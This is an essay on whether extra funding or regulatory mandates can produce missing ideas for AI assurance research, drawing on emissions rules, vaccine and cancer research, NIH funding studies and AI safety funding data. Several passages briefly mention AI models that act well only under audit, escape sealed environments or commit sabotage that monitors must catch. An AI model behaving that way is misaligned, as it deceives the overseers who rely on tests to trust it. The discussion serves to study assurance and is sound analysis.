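Some people who advise donors already say that research groups have plenty of money and that advocacy is short of it. US tax law partly explains this, because private foundations can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* similarly advised readers in September that wealthy donors had covered most of the obvious causes, while some partisan groups still needed small donations. But advocacy can also absorb only so much money. In *The Flood*, Leicht counted only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that could use the coming donations.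 People who say research has plenty of money are often trying to redirect donations towards lobbying. Their claim is too broad for assurance research, where well-known groups may have all the money they can use while an individual researcher still can't pay people to do a set of timed tasks.

### Searching for exceptional people

According to a 2023 argument for "alignment megaprojects", a shortage of talent is not separate from a shortage of money. Very few people may be able to make a useful contribution, the argument goes, but nobody is spending enormous sums to find and train them. In the last century, the US government spent heavily to find top physicists and mathematicians and give them what they needed, and basketball teams reportedly check on almost anyone over seven feet tall.

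According to this argument, a government-sized budget could pay for measures such as lifelong incomes for alignment researchers, a town where they live rent-free and a network of universities. It could also fund research on whether people can learn the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. If training programmes lack trainers, money should go to producing trainers first. On this view, researchers can't claim that the field lacks ideas or people until someone has tried such measures.

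The charge that the field hadn't seriously tried seems fair for 2023. The fellowships partly answer it, since they already choose from thousands of applicants. But most of those applicants are young, and selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Few programmes seek out established mathematicians who have never considered the subject.

It is less fair now. Astral Codex Ten describes two attempts announced in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of technical safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is starting a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027.

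Even if the institute failed completely, that might prove little. If one mathematician in a hundred would find a missing idea within five years, a group of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in a thousand, the group's chance falls to about 10 percent, and raising it to 63 percent would take 1,000 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $300 million a year, less than 1 percent of the giving that Berger forecast. Donors could therefore afford them, but with so few supervisors it would be hard to tell which of the thousand were making progress.

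Recruiting such people would also not be enough if their jobs rewarded cautious work. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives push safety researchers away from ambitious problems. A commenter posting as Buck replied that some ambitious work had been worth trying, but that research into the inner workings of models had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better projects. If experienced researchers disagree that much about which past projects were worthwhile, a committee choosing new ones is likely to favour those with early results. Long appointments would partly protect researchers from this pressure, because someone with a five-year post can risk spending two years on an approach that fails.

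## What happened when regulation forced new technology

Legal deadlines have set off surges of research in other industries, and the best-documented case is the American car industry. In 1970, amendments to the US Clean Air Act gave carmakers about five years to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 percent. At the time, nobody could build a car that met the limits. The case's usefulness as a precedent for AI depends on whether the law changed research spending and on how much of the science the companies already had.

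### Catalysts before the law

The idea of cleaning exhaust with a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, was about twenty years old. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* describes how the French engineer Eugene Houdry started work on it in 1948. By 1959 he had a muffler full of platinum-coated porcelain rods that turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water.

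The carmakers knew about catalysts too. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that as early as 1957 their joint research group called catalysts the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel). In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June California certified three catalytic devices from outside suppliers as practical and reasonably priced, which allowed the state to require exhaust controls within a year. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit controls to the 1966 models after all, using air pumps and engine adjustments of their own. An industry's estimate of what is feasible seems to depend a good deal on what the law is about to require.

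According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the US government also sued the carmakers and their trade association, alleging they had colluded to keep clean technologies off the market. The suit ended in a consent judgment.

The main technical obstacle was lead in petrol, which poisoned the platinum in the converters. Engelhard, a New Jersey catalyst company, had built converters for forklifts in the early 1960s, but on a car burning leaded petrol one lasted only 12,000 miles. The results with unleaded petrol were excellent. No research budget at Engelhard could have changed the fuel that cars used, and the company didn't push for a change because its main customers were oil companies. The change eventually came from federal rules. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* notes that in 1974 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

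When the 1970 act passed, the catalytic converter's working principle, the right metals and a version for forklifts all existed. What did not exist was a converter that could survive 50,000 miles on an ordinary car, as the act required. Equitable Growth (2016) describes the act as setting standards for which no technologies existed, which is true only of that durable converter. By contrast, William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, said in 1985 that officials had wrongly assumed the technology was available at a reasonable cost and that only standards and enforcement were missing.

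### What the companies still had to invent

Companies committed money and people almost at once. President Nixon announced an early version of the limits in February 1970, and Engelhard revived its forklift team the same day, with 33 people. The head of a laboratory at Corning Glass Works, which had never worked on catalysis, soon put more than half his staff on the problem. Corning then began building a factory before it had a product. Dexter cites one observer's estimate that General Motors invested about $215 million in developing converters.

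The catalyst needed a support with a huge surface area that would not crack when exhaust heated it by several hundred degrees in half a minute. Rodney Bagley at Corning thought of pushing soft ceramic through a die to make a honeycomb with hundreds of channels per square inch. Most colleagues said this was impossible because nobody could weld a die that fine. Bagley carved one from a single block instead, and it worked the first time.

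The ceramic took longer. Corning's researchers settled on cordierite, a compound of magnesium, aluminium and silicon, and made hundreds of samples from different clays and talcs, nearly all of which expanded too much when heated. A few honeycombs gave very low expansion readings, but nobody could repeat them. Late in 1972 Ron Lewis, a mineralogist, guessed that the needle-shaped crystals were lining up along the channels, so that they swelled into the empty space. X-rays confirmed this. He later traced the effect to clay whose plates had separated in the die, and the results became consistent once the team bought clay with the plates already separated.

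This is good evidence for the view that money brings ideas. Nobody had the explanation in 1970. Corning found it because it was paying for hundreds of samples and employed someone with the right background to notice a pattern in them. Measuring the expansion of every sample also helped, because it made an odd result stand out.

### The court case, the delays and the 1975 models

The act let the EPA postpone the limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed. Five companies applied in 1972, saying they could not mass-produce the technology in time. Engelhard contradicted them. It had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits, and later that year reached the full 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil and had not followed the EPA's exact driving cycle. Engelhard's staff testified that Chrysler then dropped Engelhard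 as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, which Chrysler denied.

Ruckelshaus refused the delay. The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to hold new hearings because the agency had not properly explored their arguments. In April the EPA granted the one-year delay for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and in July it did the same for nitrogen oxides. But it set interim limits strict enough to encourage carmakers to use converters. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1974, the EPA did so in 1975, and Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977.

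The table shows limits in grams per mile, from Dexter and from *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

| Limits | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Planned for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| In force in 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| In force in 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

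The 1975 limits were therefore 63 percent below the 1970 figure for hydrocarbons and 56 percent below it for carbon monoxide, well short of 90 percent. Even so, General Motors fitted oxidation catalysts, which burn up both pollutants, to all its 1975 cars. Chrysler fitted them to 75 percent of its cars and Ford to 70 percent. The catalysts added about $110 to the price of a car.

By then, General Motors no longer sided with Ford and Chrysler, which wanted Congress to freeze the 1974 limits. It told Congress that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to pay for themselves. Dexter suggests that it also wanted to recover its investment. A company that has spent heavily to comply with a mandate has a reason to defend it, which may be one of the mandate's less obvious benefits.

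### Nitrogen oxides

The nitrogen limit was the hardest part of the act to meet, and its deadline was postponed the longest. An oxidation catalyst adds oxygen to the exhaust, but removing nitrogen oxides requires taking oxygen away. Chemists had known for some years that adding rhodium to the platinum would do this, and in 1973 a supplier proposed a single "three-way" converter for all three pollutants. It worked only when the engine burned about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. With more air, the converter stopped removing nitrogen oxides, and with less, it stopped removing the other two pollutants.

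No carburettor of the time could hold the mixture that steady. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust, made by the German company Bosch, solved the problem when linked to a small computer that adjusted the fuel supply. Engelhard also added ceria, a compound that stores oxygen and releases it when the exhaust runs short. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president still called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced test results for a Volvo that had one. Allowing for 50,000 miles of wear, the car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides a mile. All three were within the limits that American carmakers were telling Congress they could not meet.

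Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab had a commercial motive. Rising costs at home were hurting their American sales, and they hoped to compete on technology. Dexter thinks the limits might well have been weakened without foreign companies in the market. The three-way converter reached the whole American market in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). By then Congress had loosened the nitrogen limit to 1.0 gram. The original limit of 0.4 took effect only in 1994, eighteen years after the first deadline.

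Carmakers met the requirement closest to existing technology five or six years late. The one that depended on sensors and small computers, both then just emerging, took much longer. Politics caused some of the delay, but nobody drafting the act in 1970 could have counted on cheap electronics becoming available, and a carmaker with ten times the chemistry budget would still have needed them.

### Patents and the strictness of the law

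Lee and colleagues tested whether the law caused the inventions by collecting 2,098 successful patent applications for car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the mid-1970s, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again as Congress prepared and passed stricter limits in 1990.

The researchers then related patenting to the estimated cost of pollution equipment in earlier years, their measure of how strict the rules were. They controlled for the total number of car patents, so that a general boom in car inventions would not look like an effect of the law. In some versions they also controlled for lasting differences between companies. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two strictest laws. In 1978–81, after Congress postponed the limits, the relationship was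 weakly negative.

The cost of the equipment is an imperfect measure because it depends on the device carmakers chose as well as on what the law required. The fall in the mid-1970s is also ambiguous, since companies may have relaxed when the deadlines moved or may have finished most of the work. Still, the patents show the same pattern as staffing at Engelhard and Corning and spending at General Motors, and together they leave little doubt that the law moved research money.

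Much of the money went to companies other than the carmakers. In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) combined patents with interviews, engineering papers and learning curves. They found that component suppliers were important sources of invention in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took the lead later. Suppliers could invent partly because anyone could buy a car, fit a catalytic converter and measure the emissions. Outside evaluators of a closed AI model can't freely modify and test it in this way.

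### Airbags

Another American rule from the same period provides something close to a controlled comparison. In 1970 the road safety agency ordered carmakers to protect people in the front seats by July 1973 without relying on them to buckle up, which in practice meant airbags. The same companies fought both rules, but no carmaker made airbags standard across its whole domestic range until Chrysler did in 1988.

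Airbags were arguably further along than the catalytic converter. General Motors put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for testing in the 1973 model year and offered them as an option from 1974, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The company had ordered parts for 100,000 cars but sold about 10,000 with airbags. Ford preferred a device that stopped the engine from starting until people fastened their belts, and the agency accepted it as an alternative.

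David Gerard and Lester Lave examined the emissions rules in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and then compared them with the airbag rule. In *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), they argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads. Their earlier work attributes the difference between the two cases mainly to credibility. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to keep asking for delays. The EPA could grant only the one-year extension that the act allowed, and any longer delay needed a vote in Congress.

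Lee and colleagues think this explanation overlooks the engineering, because putting an airbag in a few cars is much easier than developing a mature system that suppliers can mass-produce. Both explanations are probably partly true. Patents for car safety also rose in the 1970s, so research responded in both cases, and the safety rule failed at a later stage. Research spending under an AI mandate could likewise rise even if no developer is held to the result.

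### Scrubbers

More of the chemistry was already known when regulation required power stations to cut sulphur dioxide. A scrubber sprays flue gas with water and lime or limestone, which react with the sulphur dioxide and remove it. London power stations had washed their flue gases in the 1930s. US limits for new power plants, in effect from 1971, created a large market for scrubbers.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) used several methods to study this industry and found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public research spending did. The rules also spread scrubbers across the industry, which gave engineers experience in running them. According to Lee and colleagues' review of this research, the resulting inventions made scrubbers more effective and lowered the cost of complying.

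The comparison with public research spending matters most to the dispute over AI assurance, because it suggests that a legal requirement might do more than grants. But patents record improvements to a product better than they record the earlier science behind it, so counting them may give public research too little credit. Scrubbers also improved through use, because engineers could see within days whether a plant was emitting less sulphur and could learn from each new installation.

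### California's electric cars

In 1990 California went further than Congress and required carmakers to sell some cars that produced no exhaust. According to Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026), these had to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' new car sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. In practice only battery-electric cars qualified, and regulators expected batteries to improve quickly.

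They did not improve quickly enough. Resources, an environmental economics magazine, says that the early goals were not even close to feasible and that almost no electric cars were on the road by 2001. The regulator had to relax its requirements several times. By the start of 2003, the rule was held up in court and might have required as few as 4,650 electric cars that year, instead of the roughly 100,000 its designers had foreseen.

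The obstacle was the battery. *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (2020) points out that batteries wore out long before electric motors did, so carmakers risked paying for replacements while battery makers profited. General Motors and Toyota therefore tried to manage how a promising nickel-based battery from a small company, Ovonic, came into use. This limited their risk, but California still did not get a car that many people would buy.

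The rule survives, in revised forms, in California's clean-car programme, although the California Air Resources Board has been contesting federal action against it since 2025. Lee and colleagues credit the mandate with leading to low-emission and electric vehicles, and it probably did keep engineers working on electric drive when sales hardly justified the work. But much of the technology needed to meet the mandate came from companies it didn't cover. Lithium-ion cells, which modern electric cars use, were first sold in 1991 for consumer electronics.

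This is the closest of these cases to what sceptics expect from an AI mandate. The rule brought money into research, but a better battery took far longer than the timetable allowed, and regulators backed down. The case also shows that research can be useful even if it misses the deadline. It is unclear whether AI regulators could wait twenty years for a comparable advance.

### How strongly invention responds to demand

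Case studies can't measure how much extra invention a given amount of pressure produces. Economists have tried to estimate this from energy prices, which changed a lot after 1970 and affect inventors much as a rule does, by making certain inventions more valuable. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994. He measured how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors by looking at citations between patents, assuming that inventors cite the work they build on.

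Both higher prices and better existing knowledge significantly increased energy-saving invention. The long-run elasticity that economists usually quote from this study is about 0.35. If energy prices doubled and stayed there, energy's share of all patents would eventually rise by:

2^0.35 − 1 ≈ 27 percent

That response is real but not proportional. The estimate measures how patents respond to prices, so it can't simply be used to predict how assurance research would respond to funding. The finding about existing knowledge may transfer better. Popp found that leaving this knowledge out of the analysis distorts the estimated effect of prices, which means that the same pressure produces more invention in a field that already has many usable ideas. Catalysts in 1970 and car batteries in 1990 fit that pattern well.

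### Exhaust had a unit before it had a cure

These rules differed in how much technology existed beforehand, but engineers working under any of them could tell whether they were succeeding.

| Rule | Measure of success | What was missing at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1970 | Grams per mile | A durable support for the catalyst, and unleaded petrol |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1970 | Grams per mile | Fine control of the fuel mixture |
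| Airbags, 1970 | Forces on a dummy in a 30 mph crash | Mass production and willing buyers |
| Power-station sulphur, 1971 | Sulphur dioxide leaving the chimney | Reliable, cheaper equipment |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Share of cars sold with no exhaust | A long-lasting, affordable battery |

The failures in this table show that a good measure of success doesn't guarantee that regulation will produce the technology it demands. But we can't learn from these cases what happens when a law forces research in a field that has no way yet to measure success, as is true of AI assurance for claims about sabotage.

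The quality of the test affects how much extra funding can achieve. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 candidate methods for making models trustworthy, and ten of them work. A test that passes all ten and only 1 percent of the failures leaves about 20 candidates, half of which work. If the test instead passes half of the failures, it leaves about 505 candidates, and only 2 percent of them work. Ten times the budget would produce ten times as many candidates, but still only about 2 percent of those that passed the poor test would work. Corning's cordierite team was using something like the good test. An AI developer could be using the poor one without knowing it, because its model may recognise an audit and behave well during it.

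Supporters of a mandate can reply, with some justification, that regulators had no finished measure in 1970 either. California had set up a board in 1961 that devised a standard driving test for measuring emissions, but the choice of test remained contentious. Ford used the driving cycle to dismiss Engelhard's results, and critics of the 1976 Volvo test complained that California's procedure was less strict than the EPA's. Drivers also had to replace the Volvo's oxygen sensor every 15,000 miles, and it was unclear whether federal rules allowed that. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA held hearings and carried out its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether carmakers could comply. Suppliers and consumer groups also used the knowledge this produced.

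The airbag rule had a worse problem with its test. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the agency because the crash dummy was specified too loosely to give objective results. The agency had to improve the dummy before it could enforce the rule.

The reply is therefore partly right, but California's driving test was already nine years old when Congress acted. The later arguments were about which fuel, oil and driving cycle to use, and nobody doubted that an instrument could measure carbon monoxide in grams. The EPA's hearings were mostly about whether a converter could be ready in time, not about how to tell whether one worked.

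In 1973 the EPA learned that catalytic converters might turn sulphur in petrol into a mist of sulphuric acid, which none of the three limits covered. This gap resembles the coverage gaps in AI tests, but once someone had raised the possibility, chemists could measure the acid. Extensive testing showed that the amounts were not significant.

Car regulators have even faced a product that behaves better when tested. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered this by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. They could measure the same exhaust gas with the same kind of instrument in ordinary use, so they didn't need to get around the software.

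Some AI assurance work is at the stage that car testing had reached by the 1960s. Developers can already count how often agents escape a sealed environment or how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches. They mostly lack agreement on the test conditions, which a mandate could bring about fairly cheaply. They would also need to invent a way to measure whether a model would attempt sabotage when it had a real chance before they could support the claim that it would not.

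## Whether large research budgets have produced missing ideas

Car engineers could measure exhaust before they knew how to clean it. Medical researchers can usually measure success too, for example by counting how many vaccinated people in a trial catch a disease. Medicine is therefore an example of what large budgets achieve when researchers can recognise success but don't know how to reach it.

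### HIV and COVID-19

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no vaccine has been approved. Funders around the world spent more than half a billion dollars a year on the search through most of the 2000s and 2010s, so money was not obviously short. In the most encouraging large trial, which involved about 16,000 people in Thailand and had its results released in 2009, the vaccine cut infections by about 31 percent, too little for approval. Three later large trials ended between 2020 and 2023 without showing useful protection.

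HIV is hard to vaccinate against because it mutates very quickly, hides its outer protein behind a coat of sugars, and copies itself into the patient's own DNA soon after infection. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers lack recovered patients whose immunity they could try to reproduce. A bigger budget let them test more of the vaccines they could already make, but they still didn't know how to get the body to produce the right antibodies.

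By contrast, heavy spending on COVID-19 vaccines probably saved years, but the two leading vaccines relied on ideas that other people had already worked out. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA) to give cells instructions for making a viral protein. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The US government committed well over $10 billion, partly by ordering doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and companies built up production while trials were still running.

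| What the 2020 mRNA vaccines used | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| mRNA with altered building blocks, which provokes less inflammation | University research published in 2005 |
| Tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells | Decades of work on drug delivery, and a drug approved in 2018 |
| A spike protein held in the shape it has before infection | Work on an earlier coronavirus, published in 2017 |
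| Clinics able to run very large trials quickly | Partly from networks built for HIV vaccine trials |

The HIV search contributed to the third row as well as the fourth. The US government set up its Vaccine Research Center in the late 1990s mainly to find an HIV vaccine, and scientists there helped design the stabilised spike. Anyone judging that spending in 2019 by its stated goal would have called it a failure and missed much of its value.

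The first row shows that funders can overlook important work. Katalin Karikó, who developed the altered mRNA with Drew Weissman, had struggled for years to win grants for this kind of work, and her university demoted her in 1995. The same committees might still have turned her down even with twice the money.

HIV prevention has also advanced by a different route. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, none of the 2,134 women who received it became infected. Something similar could happen with AI if containment or monitoring provided the safety that a regulator had expected from a theory of how models generalise.

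### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after campaigners had told him in a newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer. Some in Congress wanted the disease conquered by the country's bicentenary in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to more than $750 million in 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

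He was right about the timetable. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, and much of that decline is because fewer people smoke.

Some of the money nevertheless paid for an important idea that the programme wasn't looking for. The institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause cancer in humans, and most human cancers turned out to have other causes. But in 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues, who were studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens, reported that the virus's cancer gene was an altered copy of a gene found in healthy cells. This helped explain how damage to a person's own genes can start a tumour.

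US regulators approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec in 2001, thirty years after Nixon signed the act. The drug blocks a protein made by one such faulty gene. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) note in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* that its maker, Novartis, used decades of government-funded research on gene mutation and cell signalling. Some of the groundwork is older than the act, since researchers had described the abnormal chromosome behind this leukaemia in 1960.

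Research money seems to have two separate effects in these cases. When people already know the path, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, it shortens the journey. When they don't, it pays for more attempts at finding one, and these tend to pay off late and sometimes for a different problem. If each of N projects has a chance p of ever producing a usable method, and the successful ones take τ years on average, the chance of having at least one method by year t is:

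1 − (1 − p × (1 − e^(−t/τ)))^N

The table uses invented values of 2 percent for p and 15 years for τ, and treats the projects as independent.

| Projects | Chance of a method within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 52% |
| 500, all equally promising | 94% | over 99% |
| 500, with the extra 450 a tenth as promising | 42% | 75% |

By these numbers, ten times the money could be very effective if the extra projects are nearly as good as the first fifty. People who say that assurance lacks ideas are in effect assuming that the last row is right, or that p is much lower throughout.

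### Doubling a research budget

Famous discoveries can't show what an average research dollar achieves. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of basic biological research. Its yearly spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The increase was 76 percent after adjusting for consumer price inflation, or 66 percent after adjusting for the faster-rising cost of biomedical research.

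There is no clear evidence that larger budgets for US biomedical research increased its scientific output. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not take a larger share of US scientific articles, even though they took a larger share of the basic research budget. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, although the difference was larger for younger scientists.

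This is weaker evidence against the value of funding than it may seem. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting articles doesn't show whether they got better. They also wrote only about five years after the doubling ended, too soon for it to have produced many new drugs.

They object mainly to how quickly the budget grew. Hiring staff and setting up laboratories causes disruption, which they assume grows faster than the number of laboratories. If it grows with the square of the number opened in a year, opening 50 in one year causes 2,500 units of disruption, while opening 10 a year for five years causes 500. Some of the budget increase may also have gone into higher pay, the effect Goolsbee described.

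When the growth stopped, the larger workforce remained. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, spending in 2007 was 6.6 percent below its 2004 level. Previous NIH grant holders submitted more applications, and their success rate fell from 35 percent in 2003 to 24 percent in 2006. Young researchers suffered most, because laboratories had taken on many more of them than there were permanent posts. An AI mandate with a single deadline could easily cause the same rapid growth and decline.

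The doubling also did little to change who received the money. The average age of scientists winning their first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005, a trend Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame on the doubling. They cite evidence that scientists make major breakthroughs mostly in their thirties and forties, and later than they used to because they have more to learn first. A surge in funding given out under existing rules may therefore pay for a lot of work on known approaches and fewer attempts at new ones than its size suggests.

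### Patents per grant dollar

Azoulay and colleagues got a more favourable result when they studied small differences in funding. Areas with good scientific prospects tend to attract more grants, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would exaggerate the effect of the money. The researchers avoided this problem by using the NIH's system for awarding grants. Committees score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so an area that happens to have more of its borderline applications above the line gets extra money for reasons largely unrelated to its prospects.

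They compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls, counting only applications within 25 places of the cut-off. Then they linked each grant to the papers it supported, and those papers to company patents that cited them or similar papers. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents.

In the estimates with the most controls, a one percent rise in funding was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percent in company patents citing the funded research. For the wider group of patents on related science, the rise was about 0.5 percent. Both responses are strong, which makes it unlikely that extra grants are mostly wasted.

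The two studies may both be right, because they concern different kinds of funding increase. A windfall gives one small area a little more money while funding for the rest of science stays the same, so that area can hire from others. A doubling gives every area more money at once, so they all compete for the same people. An assurance mandate would probably resemble a windfall at first, because assurance is small compared with AI research as a whole and could draw people from it. It would become more like a doubling once the budget could fund more work than the available people could lead.

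Some other findings fit the vaccine and cancer stories. Half of the patents resulting from the grants were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. About fifteen years after funding, patents had cited research from over 60 percent of grants at the institute for infectious diseases, but only 20 percent at the institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against treating this gap as a measure of value for money, because innovation is easier in some areas than others. Their warning is fair, and such differences are also to be expected if missing ideas limit research, since psychiatrists have known far less about the causes of the illnesses they study than people who study infections.

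Patents are still a poor measure of missing ideas, because a minor change to a known drug counts as much as a drug that works in a new way. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat found that basic and applied grants helped generate patents about equally often. A funder that backs only applied work therefore can't assume it will get more usable results.

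### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A mandate would also need people to move into assurance from other subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how willing scientists are to change topics, using NIH competitions that reserve money for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He examined how whether a scientist applied was related to the money offered and the competition's closeness to the scientist's earlier work.

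When the NIH offered funding for specific topics, scientists mostly stayed close to what they already knew. Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that it takes about $4 million in expected funding to get a scientist to change their research by 30 percent, while the NIH competitions typically offered $2–3 million for a whole topic. Because NIH budgets varied partly by chance, Myers could also compare winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

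Myers's online appendix shows that even a small change of project can be expensive. In one example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would need about four times the expected grant money to choose an average next project over one closer to the Zika work. The closer project is a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and the average one appears to be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, though most outsiders would call both vaccine research.

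If redirecting AI researchers cost as much as redirecting biologists, the $140 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025 would have shifted the work of about 35 people by 30 percent. The true cost is probably lower, because a biologist may have to replace equipment costing over $100,000, while an AI researcher can often use the same computers. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. For a mandate, the fading of the shift after four or five years may matter more than the cost, since many of the people brought in by a temporary surge could leave before their search produced results.

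### Twenty years of AI safety funding

A dataset on AI safety released in July 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, new organisations and papers, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Preprints (papers released before peer review) were also counted by keyword search. The stated conclusion is that money and research attention shift at different times, with one often following the other by years.

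Interpretability is the most striking example. The dataset records only $1.04 million in grants for it, while its preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Its ratio of papers to funding is 37 times the field's average.

This gap comes mostly from what the dataset counts as funding. It leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers, although the September 2025 headcount listed 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, more than ten times all the grants recorded. The dataset also counts venture capital separately, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Adding that one investment, with the field's average held fixed, would cut the factor from 37 to about 0.75, meaning interpretability would get slightly less attention than expected for its funding.

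How the dataset classifies government money causes a similar problem. It counts the British institute's £100 million start-up funding as field-building but the Canadian and Australian institutes' budgets as evaluations, although all three institutes test models. Moving the British money to evaluations would raise evaluation funding from about $97 million to $222 million and reduce field-building from $326 million to $201 million, reversing their order. The Canadian and Australian budgets also cover five and four years respectively, so part of the sudden increase in evaluation funding in 2024 and 2025 was still unspent.

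The author acknowledges other limits. The dataset has more events from recent years partly because the author searched those years more thoroughly, and dropping the word "interpretability" from one search cut that search's count severalfold. The dataset also has no measure of whether a line of research worked, so it can't show that money produced an idea.

The evaluation groups now known as METR and Apollo Research started in 2022 and 2023, before most of the recorded evaluation money arrived. This order fits a pattern in which a few people show that a method is workable and funders then pay to expand it. Research on learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model, grew in a similar way. Preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, after companies had adopted the method to make better products. This research made rapid progress on a known method, but it didn't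 give anyone a way to show that a model has no hidden goals.

Searches for a missing theory have had less money or less time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on mathematical theories of ideal agents before turning to policy and communications in 2024. The HIV vaccine search spent more than sixty times the institute's budget of about $7.5 million a year. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Neither team found what it was looking for, but their failures are weak evidence about what a large, steady budget could do.

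### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability is the closest AI safety has come to such a test. Researchers hoped to read a model's aims from its inner workings, which could distinguish a well-behaved model from one that only appears well-behaved. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Early work in 2020 traced small groups of connected neurons in image-recognition networks, such as a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. Language models were harder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers responded with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to describe the first one's activity using a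 long list of features, with only a few active at once. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of features in one of its commercial models. When researchers increased the strength of a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

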